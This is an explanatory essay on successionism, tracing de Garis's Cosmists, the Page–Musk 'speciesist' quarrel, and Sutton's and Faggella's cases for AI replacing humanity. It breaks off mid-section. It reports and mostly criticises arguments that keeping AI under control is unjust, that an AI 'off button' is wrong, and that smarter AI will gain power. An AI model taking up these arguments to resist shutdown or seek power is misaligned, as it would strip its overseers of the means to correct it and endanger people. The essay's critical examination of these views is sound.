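# People who openly favor AI succeeding humanity, from de Garis's Cosmists to today's successionists

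## De Garis's Cosmists and the people now called successionists

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out. Its supporters mostly argue that machines could come to know, feel and do more than humans can, and might even become our moral superiors, in which case clinging to human control would be a mistake. Many of them therefore object to AI companies' usual goal of aligning their systems with human values. The term is new. The journalist Sigal Samuel went to a New York symposium on the idea in September 2025. She reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with some guests who did not call themselves successionists.

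The idea that AI should succeed humanity is older than the word "successionist". Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, was already lecturing on it around the turn of the century. He called its supporters Cosmists and their opponents Terrans, and he predicted that the two would go to war and kill billions.

### The artilect and the three camps

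De Garis gives the most compact version of his scheme in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper. He uses "artilect" (from "artificial intellect") for a machine with mental powers trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He bases that figure on an estimate of raw speed. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. De Garis then supposes a computer that stores one bit on every atom. A handheld object has around 10²⁴ atoms, and if each can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second), the object processes roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, or 10²⁴ times as many as the brain. He estimates that a computer the size of an asteroid would process 10³⁶ times as many.

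De Garis grants that speed alone is not enough for intelligence, and that engineers would still have to learn from neuroscience how brains produce it. He also extended Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) to predict storage of one bit per atom by 2020, but commercial memory came nowhere near that. The conflict he foresaw does not depend on how fast hardware improves, because it requires only machines well beyond human ability and people who disagree about building them.

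Those people fall into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects. Terrans, from the Latin for earth, want to stop them. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their brains. The name "Cosmist" can be confusing because Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and other Russian thinkers introduced the word "Cosmism" around 1900, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived it in *Cosmist Manifesto* for a broad philosophy of life in a posthuman age. De Garis uses "Cosmist" more narrowly, for anyone who would build artilects knowing that they might wipe out humanity.

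### Why build them, and at whose risk

The Cosmist argument that de Garis finds strongest is the "big picture". People live about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars, and their daily concerns seem pathetic to him by comparison. An artilect need not die or stay on Earth, and Cosmists want something that began here to travel through the cosmos, understand it and reshape it. Another argument is religious. De Garis expects most Cosmists to dismiss the traditional faiths as superstition but still feel the impulse behind them, which Cosmism could satisfy as a "scientist's religion" with plenty of awe and no miracles. Building the artilect would then be close to an act of worship, and he expects Cosmists to feel that they are making gods, with humanity as the stepping stone.

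His remaining arguments are reasons to expect that people will build artilects. He argues that curiosity and striving are in our genes, so not building them would go against our nature. Once artificial brains are the world's largest industry, that industry will be very hard to stop. And neither the American nor the Chinese defense ministry can risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots. These arguments could all be true without giving anyone a reason to be glad about the outcome. De Garis (2001) makes this distinction himself, writing "Can does not imply ought" in an early draft of *The Artilect War*, the book from which the paper takes its title.

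De Garis uses a story to argue that humanity ought to build artilects. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that multicellular life can never evolve. There are never any plants or animals, and so no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis thinks anyone who calls this a tragedy should also call it a tragedy if humanity never builds artilects, whose equivalent of the Ninth we aren't intelligent enough to imagine. He adds that the evolution of larger creatures was bad for the bacteria, which were eaten in vast numbers. His Cosmists accept a similar trade-off for humanity because they count one artilect as "worth" a trillion trillion human beings.

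Bacteria, however, could not make plans, worry about their descendants or be asked for permission. The Terrans' angriest complaint is that Cosmists who build artilects risk everyone else's lives along with their own, including those of people who wanted no part in it. De Garis has the Terrans call this supremely selfish. Moving the work to the asteroids would not remove the risk, because the artilects could still come back. The 2008 paper contains no Cosmist answer to the charge.

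The Cosmists also cannot say how large the risk is. De Garis expected engineers to breed artilects by mutating circuits, testing them and keeping the best. He made his own neural networks this way, and he admits that he usually did not bother to work out how they functioned. Builders who cannot predict what a machine will do cannot promise that it will be kind. De Garis, a Cosmist himself, thought Cosmists would find this argument very hard to refute.

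### From parties to war

De Garis calls the issue "species dominance" and expects it to shape this century's politics the way the question "Who should own capital?" shaped the politics of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. That question split the world into capitalists and communists and led to the cold war. He sees even less room for compromise this time, because the choice is either to build artilects or not.

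In de Garis's scenario, household robots get cleverer every year, their owners notice the gap closing, and a debate once confined to technical people spreads to everyone else. Political parties form around the three camps. As the debate grows more hostile, someone assassinates the head of a brain-building company, and others burn robot factories. Both sides then prepare for war. The Terrans can win only before artilects exist, so they plan to strike first. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves in advance.

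De Garis extrapolates the death toll, which he calls "gigadeath", from earlier wars. About a million people died in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, so he reasons that a major war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons should kill billions. Three wars are weak evidence for a trend, and because the extrapolation doesn't depend on AI, it would give the same toll for a late-century war about anything. In the 2001 draft he acknowledges that he has no crystal ball and that his account of the war is speculation.

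De Garis also expected the debate too soon. In 2001 he thought intellectuals would be arguing vigorously about artilects before 2010, but the name "successionist" came into use only around 2025.

The closest thing de Garis has to data comes from shows of hands at the end of his talks, when he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but the votes ranged from 40/60 to 60/40 and were often evenly split. He first suspected that people new to the subject were voting more or less at random, so he rewrote the talk to dwell on gigadeath and the Terran case, but the split did not change. He came to believe that individuals were themselves divided, because listeners kept telling him that they felt torn, as he did.

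That may be right, but the votes are weak evidence. De Garis reports no head counts, and the voters had chosen to attend a lecture on godlike machines, given by a man who longed to build them, and voted just after hearing it. De Garis himself did not expect the result to hold under pressure. He wrote that fear would win and the majority would side with the Terrans.

De Garis's own position has been unstable for decades. He was undecided for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for demanding a choice that he would not make. He then chose a side, writing, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." In the same chapter he describes himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and says he is writing to raise the alarm. He also recalls that the Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, so the thought of history remembering him as the "father of gigadeath" horrifies him. He still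 kept building brains. The most recent account of his views, from June 2026, is Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), a written summary of a 90-minute interview. It describes him as still torn, so impressed by current AI systems that he treats them almost as intellectual companions, and doubtful that people can keep lasting control of self-improving machines.

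### Heirs and look-alikes

Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organized the New York symposium and who hopes for a "worthy successor" to humanity, names de Garis as an early influence and says he found his work in 2012. In an essay for Emerj, the company he runs, Faggella writes that since 2013 he has been urging humanity to decide together what it should turn itself into, and to get there without "horrendous, competitive, violent conflicts". De Garis had worked on the same problem, lying awake looking for a realistic way to avoid the war, but he never found one and gave up. Faggella thinks business and government leaders could take steps to prevent it.

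The case is weaker for the two most eminent people, Google co-founder Larry Page and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). They hold, or reportedly hold, views that de Garis would have called Cosmist, but neither is on record as crediting him. They could as easily have met the idea elsewhere. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, had already described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that they would work for their parents for a time and then seek their own fortunes while the parents faded away.

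Cosmists and successionists also differ in doctrine. De Garis asked his audiences about a risk. An engineer who builds superintelligence, hopes humans survive and admits they may not is a Cosmist by his test but not a successionist. A successionist says that losing humanity's place, and perhaps humanity itself, would be acceptable if what came after were good enough. One AI company researcher at the symposium told Samuel that it was fine if no humans survived, since AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. De Garis wrote equally cold passages about humanity as one insignificant species on one little planet, but he also had nightmares about the prospect.

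### Transhumanists, accelerationists and Cyborgs

People often confuse successionism with two neighboring movements. Transhumanists want people to use technology to live much longer, sharpen their minds and eventually upload them to computers. They may give up their bodies, but what replaces them is supposed to be a continuation of the people who exist now. Vox distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether, though people from both groups socialized after the symposium.

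The other movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), does overlap. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist and former Google engineer who posts on X as "Beff Jezos". Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote with the pseudonymous bayeslord, declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and contrasts e/acc with transhumanism on this point. They follow the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic bias toward bigger and smarter civilizations that find and use more free energy. Verdon can sound a good deal like a Cosmist. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he says that other people claim to be building an artificial god, while e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

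Even so, e/acc is mainly a doctrine about speed. Fortune (2023) says its followers believe that pursuing technological progress, almost regardless of the consequences, is the only ethical course. Some of their reasons concern living people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the host introduces them as believing that progress in AI is "a great social equalizer". They can have no special loyalty to biology without wanting it gone. Someone can put "e/acc" in a profile because they want cheap energy and new medicines, while a successionist may prefer to go slowly so that the right successor arrives.

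Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label covers only those who want wholly new machines to displace us, which lets a larger group escape scrutiny. That group belongs to what Torres calls the TESCREAL movement, an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism and five related creeds. Its members also expect posthumans to take over from the present species, but they want to be those posthumans. Torres cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive and who signed up with a company to have his brain digitized after death. Torres also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

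In de Garis's terms these are the Cyborgs, and Torres's case against them is close to the one he wrote for his Terrans, without the violence. Torres describes a plan with two steps, creating posthumans and then letting them replace everyone else. Some people accept the first step and reject the second, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres finds this implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to their superiors and would still use up resources. But predicting where a plan leads doesn't show much about what the planners want, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Calling such people "pro-extinctionist" charges them with a consequence they don't accept, which is fair in an argument but unreliable for counting how many people belong to a camp.

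De Garis, coming from the other side, didn't believe in the Cyborg compromise either. It could prevent the conflict only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, which he thought obviously wouldn't happen. A speck the size of a grain of sugar could outcompute a human brain by a factor of trillions, so a mother who put one in her baby's head would, to a Terran, have replaced the baby with an "artilect in human disguise." He also thought that if he himself grew into a mind as large as an asteroid, his old "I" would be lost in it. He wondered why anyone would bother with the intermediate stages when they could build the artilect from scratch and think of it as a child.

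## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

Nearly everything the public knows about Larry Page's views on machines and humanity comes from other people's memories of his arguments with Elon Musk. The two were close friends, and Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto. They fell out over AI, and at some point Page called Musk a "specieist" (a "specist" in some tellings) for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

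### The quarrel in Napa

The physicist Max Tegmark gives the fullest eyewitness account in *Life 3.0* (2017). He places the argument at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley on July 18, 2015. At dinner Page told Tegmark that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk began a debate that ran into the small hours in front of a growing circle of guests. As Tegmark tells it, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. His main worries were that "AI paranoia" would delay this or that the military would take over AI.

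Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist", which Tegmark defines as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

Tegmark was not neutral, since he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute to promote research on AI safety, and Musk had attended its conference in Puerto Rico that January. But he writes about Page with affection, and he published the story seven years before Musk sued OpenAI.

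*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report, evidently describes the same night. It places the conversation at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, where some of the more than 30 guests gathered around a fire pit to listen. In this version, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. The reporters spoke to two unnamed people who had been at the party, one of whom may have been Tegmark. Page's talk of merging, which is missing from Tegmark's book, makes him sound more like one of de Garis's Cyborgs.

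Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, places the quarrel two years earlier, at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa (*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, 2023, adapted from his book). Musk warned that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page considered this sentimental nonsense and called him a "specist", and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Isaacson doesn't say who told him this, but he spent a lot of time with Musk, and Musk is the most likely source.

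Musk's own accounts fit both dates. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* describes a legal complaint in which he places the "specist" exchange before Google bought DeepMind, the London AI lab, in January 2014. At the trial he spoke of a meeting in 2015. The two men may well have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in late-night conversations with Page. Retellings have confused the dates further. Business Insider attached the "pro-human" line from Isaacson's 2013 scene to the 2015 party. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of a Wall Street Journal essay, moves the conversation in Tegmark's book to 2017, the year the book came out.

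The accounts also differ on what ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues quote Musk calling the insult "the last straw" and write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party. But Musk told Isaacson that Page refused to see him because Musk had recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's top AI scientists, for OpenAI. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) presents this second version, which makes the break look more like a fight over staff than a philosophical dispute.

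It seems safe to say that Page called Musk a "speciesist", or something close to it, and that he welcomed digital life as the next step in evolution. He does not appear to have confirmed or denied the story in public. None of these accounts has him saying that human extinction would be acceptable. Isaacson's comes closest, but the word it uses is "surpassed", which doesn't mean "killed", and in Tegmark's account Page expects things to turn out well. The little that Page has said publicly on the subject suggests that he cares about human survival. In 2014 he praised Musk's plan to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called it "a worthy goal", though someone could say that and still expect machines to succeed humans eventually.

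### The story in court

Musk testified under oath in a federal courtroom in Oakland on April 28, 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it at least $38 million. He was now suing it, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and wanted more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft.

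The anecdote helped Musk's case. If OpenAI was founded to defend humanity against a man who was not very concerned about its survival, then turning the lab into a business looks like a betrayal of more than its donors. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the suit was "sour grapes" after a lost power struggle. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that the company argued Musk wanted to slow its growth and strengthen xAI, a competitor he owned. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial, and she remarked on people's reluctance to put humanity's future "into Mr. Musk's hands".

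The story may still be true. Musk had been telling it for years, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told". But it is too simple an explanation of why OpenAI exists, because if Page delivered the insult in July 2015, Musk was already alarmed about AI. He had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind in late 2013, saying that Page should not control the future of AI, and had met President Obama in May 2015 to warn him about the technology.

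### What the charge of speciesism proves

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for a leaflet against experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that discounting a creature's suffering because of its species is a prejudice like racism. Nobody has recorded Page setting out his own argument in full, but the charge against Musk needs something like this:

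1. Species alone does not settle how much a being matters. What settles it is something about the being itself, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer.
2. A digital mind could have whatever that is.
3. So to prefer humans simply because they are human is a prejudice.

Most people accept the first premise when they think about a friendly alien in pain. Musk has at times seemed happy to reject it. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes him saying in April 2023, "Yes, I'm a specist, okay. You got me." A columnist welcomed the remark in Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023), complaining that believing humankind is special now counts as "a vile bigotry". Being proud of the label doesn't answer the argument, because it leaves open what is special about us and whether a machine could have it too.

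The second premise is harder to judge, because nobody knows what consciousness requires. That makes Page's dinner remark to Tegmark puzzling. Machines might not be conscious, so someone who ranks them below people may be responding to a real difference rather than to the fact that they are made of silicon. Page was more careful in Isaacson's version, where he asked why consciousness would be less valuable *if* a machine could replicate it.

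Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than Page needs. Equal consideration would forbid people to torture a digital mind or delete it on a whim, but it would not entitle that mind to take anyone's place. Human interests would still count, and some eight billion people have an interest in staying alive and running their own affairs. A mind that nobody has built yet also has no interests to ignore, so it is hard to call a decision not to build it bigotry.

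Equal treatment of humans and machines doesn't justify succession without the further claim that machine minds would be better, by enough to outweigh the loss of us. In the essay that Slashdot excerpts, Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, describes a feeling common at AI researchers' dinners and parties that a "mind virus" makes people favor humans over AI, when they ought to "get out of the way". Lanier is a critic describing private talk, and he thinks the believers are few, though influential. The reasoning comes from the essay, not from Lanier: it is unjust to favor humans, and consciousness in the universe will be superior if AIs supplant us. But the claim about superior consciousness ranks AI minds above human ones by quality, and a person can reject that ranking without giving any weight to species. The talk of competition in the Times report doesn't justify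 succession either, because the claim that the best intelligence would win is a prediction about power, unless "best" already means "most deserving".

### Alexander's alien fleet

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed the disagreement between Page and Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He could accept a future in which AIs with recognizable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy along with some cyborgs, make art that we couldn't follow, and remember us fondly. In another future he describes, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He wants to know which of these Page would get. He thinks a successor worth having would be conscious, and he would more willingly accept one made of many distinct individuals than a single hive mind. He also hopes it would care about art, philosophy and science, and warns that training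 an AI ruthlessly toward one goal might remove those interests.

He doubts that people will merge with machines by default, which conflicts with the view the Times report attributes to Page. He points out that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but that it's a terrible idea. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but after that the grandmasters no longer helped.

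Alexander then supposes that the successors are as good as anyone could wish, and he still objects. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would want to stop them if we could, and he doesn't think this would make Page a speciesist, just as Native Americans weren't racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He reasons that beings have basic rights to life, liberty and property, which superior minds may not override. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

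This seems right about the fleet, and it needs no premise about human superiority. An alien could say the same if we invaded.

But a defender of Page can reply that if digital minds are persons, they too have a right to liberty, and people who keep them under permanent control are violating it. Page made that complaint in Tegmark's account, and Richard Sutton makes a similar one about keeping AI subservient. Suppose we set digital minds free and they never hurt anyone. They think faster than we do and copy themselves, and each year they own a little more of the economy, while people have fewer children and eventually dwindle away. There has been no invasion, and it is hard to say whose rights anyone has violated. Alexander can't easily object to this outcome. In his own optimistic story humans may die out, perhaps because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships".

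This is the best answer available to Page's side, but it applies only once the minds exist. Until then, people can decline to create beings they could neither control justly nor compete with, and no one is worse off. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the kind of AI he would be comfortable handing the future to won't appear by default, and that people should work to make it.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

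Musk's position has become harder to read since the trial. In August 2014, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts, he tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately looking more probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and hands over control. In April 2025 he repeated the idea but left out "hope" and "unfortunately". On October 5, 2026, he wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

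*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to the post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called it "fucking terrifying" and said the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and burned it, and that his "endgame is finally clear".

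Musk does not say that in the post, though. He says what would count as success for a bootloader, which he had long feared was our role. He may have been making the best of an outcome he thinks he can't prevent. He also doesn't mention people disappearing. Superintelligence could travel to the stars while humans stay here or go with it. Musk has said in an interview that he wants humans "along for the ride", though he expects them to end up with less than 1 percent of all intelligence. He testified in April that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims at "AI-human symbiosis", which is closer to the Cyborg's hope than to replacement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he recast the old warning while keeping his concerns about safety.

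Musk's "pro-human" position was never a Terran refusal to build the machines. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he compared AI in court to a "very smart child" whom nobody can control once it grows up, but whose parents can instill good values first. In his argument with Page, he defended the flicker of *consciousness*, and if consciousness is what matters, Page's question about conscious machines is fair. When Musk founded xAI, he told Isaacson that a truth-seeking AI would probably want to preserve humanity "because we are an interesting part of the universe", a reason that protects people only as long as the AI finds them interesting.

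Dean Ball of OpenAI, which Musk has sued, read the October post much as Marcus did. He added that Musk had also suggested, around the same week, that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that their interests count morally. If Ball's description is accurate, Musk now accepts much of the argument that Page used against him, and their remaining disagreement is about whether humans will still be around.

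## Sutton's and Faggella's arguments for welcoming succession

Richard Sutton has argued for AI succession on the record and at length. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Many AI researchers know him best for "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay arguing that systems that learn using huge amounts of computation eventually outperform systems built on researchers' existing knowledge.

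At a Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best, and asked who would get to define them. According to Rifat's write-up of the session, *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton pointed out that people with different goals mostly live together in peace, and he thought free AIs could do the same. He would keep self-driving cars as tools, but he thought it might be right to treat some powerful AIs as citizens and wrong to treat them as slaves. He said they might eventually become our "successors".

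### Four steps to succession

Sutton gave a fuller version in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. He thinks succession is inevitable for four reasons:

1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
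4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion is milder than it first sounds, because he expects succession either to AI or to humans augmented by AI. A world run by de Garis's Cyborgs would therefore fulfill his prediction. None of the four steps in his argument requires anyone to die, and Patel accepted all four.

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies without a world government or an agreement on how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a much harder case, because whoever breaks an agreement stands to gain far more. Still, Sutton's argument requires coordination to fail every time, and the lack of a world government doesn't establish that it will. His claim that researchers won't stop at the human level also assumes that coordination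 will fail, since they could stop if governments made them.

The claim that researchers will figure out intelligence is the safest of the four, though Sutton thinks the field has a good way to go. He regards large language models as a dead end because they don't keep learning from experience once people are using them. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he presented an alternative design, called OaK, at MIT. OaK needs reliable continual learning, the ability of a network to learn new things without forgetting old ones. He said the field had needed this for 40 years and still didn't have it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, a company he has since co-founded to build agents that learn this way. But his claim is only that researchers will succeed "eventually", with no deadline,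 and other engineers may get to superintelligence by a route he dislikes.

The last step, from intelligence to power, is weaker. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it. Sutton told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the bombs or the nation states, which suggests that power depends on institutions at least as much as on intelligence. He could answer that differences among people are tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees now live where we let them. But chimpanzees had no part in designing us, while the people who build a superintelligence have some influence over its goals. Sutton follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so a superintelligence would be very good at getting power if its goals called for it.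 This step is therefore most convincing for machines that people leave free to set their own goals, as Sutton recommends.

Sutton's prediction that the most intelligent beings will accumulate power also undermines his hopes for peace. People with different goals get along partly because no one person is much stronger than everyone else put together. If the most intelligent beings accumulate power, that balance won't last. In Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to the idea that smarter beings exterminate less smart ones, and said the historical record contained "virtually zero instances" of it. That seems to overlook the many species humans have wiped out, usually without meaning to. Sutton agreed that the aim should be to avoid dominance, but he has not explained how to reconcile this with his prediction.

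Succession looks likely on these premises if nothing changes, but "inevitable" is too strong. Rifat reports that participants in the Toronto session agreed that technological history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter.

### From "will happen" to "should be embraced"

Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should welcome it. De Garis had already warned that "can" does not imply "ought", and "will" doesn't imply it either. Sutton partly accepts this, since he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. But in the abstract for his February 2026 lecture at UCLA, *The future of AI*, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Death is inevitable too, but a person can accept dying at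 ninety and still take care when crossing the road. If succession is inevitable but can be good or bad, the sensible response is to work hard to get a good one.

Sutton therefore needs separate reasons to welcome succession, and he has two. For the first, he asks people to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. Plants, animals and people are replicators, and we can make new intelligent beings by having children without understanding how intelligence works. He says that because machines are designed, their makers understand them and can change them in new ways and at new speeds, and that the machines will go on to design other machines. He counts this as one of four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things.

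A later stage in the history of the universe isn't necessarily better than an earlier one, though. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out one day, which will also be a major stage, and nobody feels proud of it. The universe has no known point of view, so anyone who speaks for it has to rely on some values of their own. Sutton's love of understanding and novelty reflects the values of a human scientist.

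Sutton's own research also blurs the line between replicated and designed minds. He told his MIT audience that the core of an intelligent agent might fit in about five pages of code, with nothing in it specific to the world, and that the agent would develop its knowledge and concepts by itself. Its designers would understand the code, but after some years of experience the agent's beliefs and desires might be as hard for them to read as a teenager's. Such an agent would be a great achievement, but its designers would have the understanding that Sutton celebrates for only a small part of it.

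Sutton's other reason for welcoming succession is that AIs are our offspring. He told Patel that we can choose whether to be proud of them and celebrate their achievements or to say that they aren't us and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. But if we can choose whether to see machines as kin, kinship can't be the reason for welcoming them, because we would need some other reason to make that choice.

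Sutton also uses the comparison with children to argue against control. In the Wall Street Journal essay excerpted by Slashdot, he asks whether parents would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but children spend most of two decades weaker than the adults who teach them how to behave, and after that they live under courts and police. A superintelligence might never be weaker than the people teaching it, and courts and police might not constrain it.

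The essayist then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK". His answer depends heavily on that condition, and it is hard to see how eight billion people on one planet could hold back a universe. The essayist accuses people who think this way of believing that might makes right. The accusation fits an earlier post on X, in which Sutton asked why AIs shouldn't be more powerful than people if they become smarter and so could be. In his answer about extinction, he appeals instead to how good the universe would be, though he says little about what would make it good.

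### Patel's objections

Patel did not dispute that succession was coming, but he doubted that kinship with our successors was any comfort. The Nazis were human, he said, and people who thought the next generation would be Nazis would be quite concerned about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people already have little control over events, and that how we feel about change depends on how good we think things are now, which he thinks is pretty bad. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have been fed up with the tsar and still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

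Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to always get our way because we were here first. He thinks people should work on their own goals and their families. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future follow one person's plan, because other people have other plans, which will lead to conflict.

This is a good argument against utopian planners. It is an even better one against building superintelligence, because researchers who build humanity's successor would be deciding the future of people who never agreed to it.

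Patel then said that good parents don't script their children's careers but do try to raise honest people who will refuse to do harm, and that we could aim for the same with AI. Sutton first asked whether there were any universal values, then came close to agreeing. He added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. That condition is hard to reconcile with what he told the Journal's essayist, because being wiped out is not voluntary. If he means it, he needs to explain how billions of people could consent to succession or refuse it.

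He gave no sign that month of sharing Patel's worries. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him telling a conference in Shanghai that certain organizations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it. Some probably do, but that isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella also expects humanity to give way to AI, but he is more selective: he thinks many possible AIs would be terrible successors, and he has tried to describe the right one. He was already discussing the question in May 2024 on the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*. Sutner reports his written definition of a worthy successor in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. Such a successor would be more capable and more intelligent than all of humanity, better at surviving, and "subsequently" of greater moral value.

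The word "subsequently" is strange there because it suggests that moral value follows from being intelligent and hard to kill. Faggella's other requirements rule out a successor with only those qualities, such as a sufficiently advanced virus. A worthy successor must also be conscious and capable of open-ended self-creation, which he calls autopoiesis, after the biologists' term for a system that keeps producing itself. He means that it should keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience and value, well beyond any that humans know about. He discussed both traits, and some succession scenarios to avoid, with the writer Robert Wright in *AI After Us* (2026).

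Faggella tied the traits together with an image he used in New York. Vox reports that he compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it. He asks whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine. He told the audience that people could tie their moral aspirations eternally "to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

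Three imaginary machines illustrate which successors Faggella's test would accept. The first cures every disease and settles the galaxy but isn't conscious. It does well on capability and survival, but without consciousness the flame has gone out, so he should regard handing the world to it as a catastrophe.

The second is conscious and perfectly happy but no longer develops. It will enjoy the same pleasant afternoon for a billion years. It fails on self-creation, but someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might call it ideal. Faggella could answer that a mind that has stopped learning won't survive the first surprise, or that it will never find undiscovered kinds of value. The second answer assumes that such kinds exist and are worth more than a billion years of contentment.

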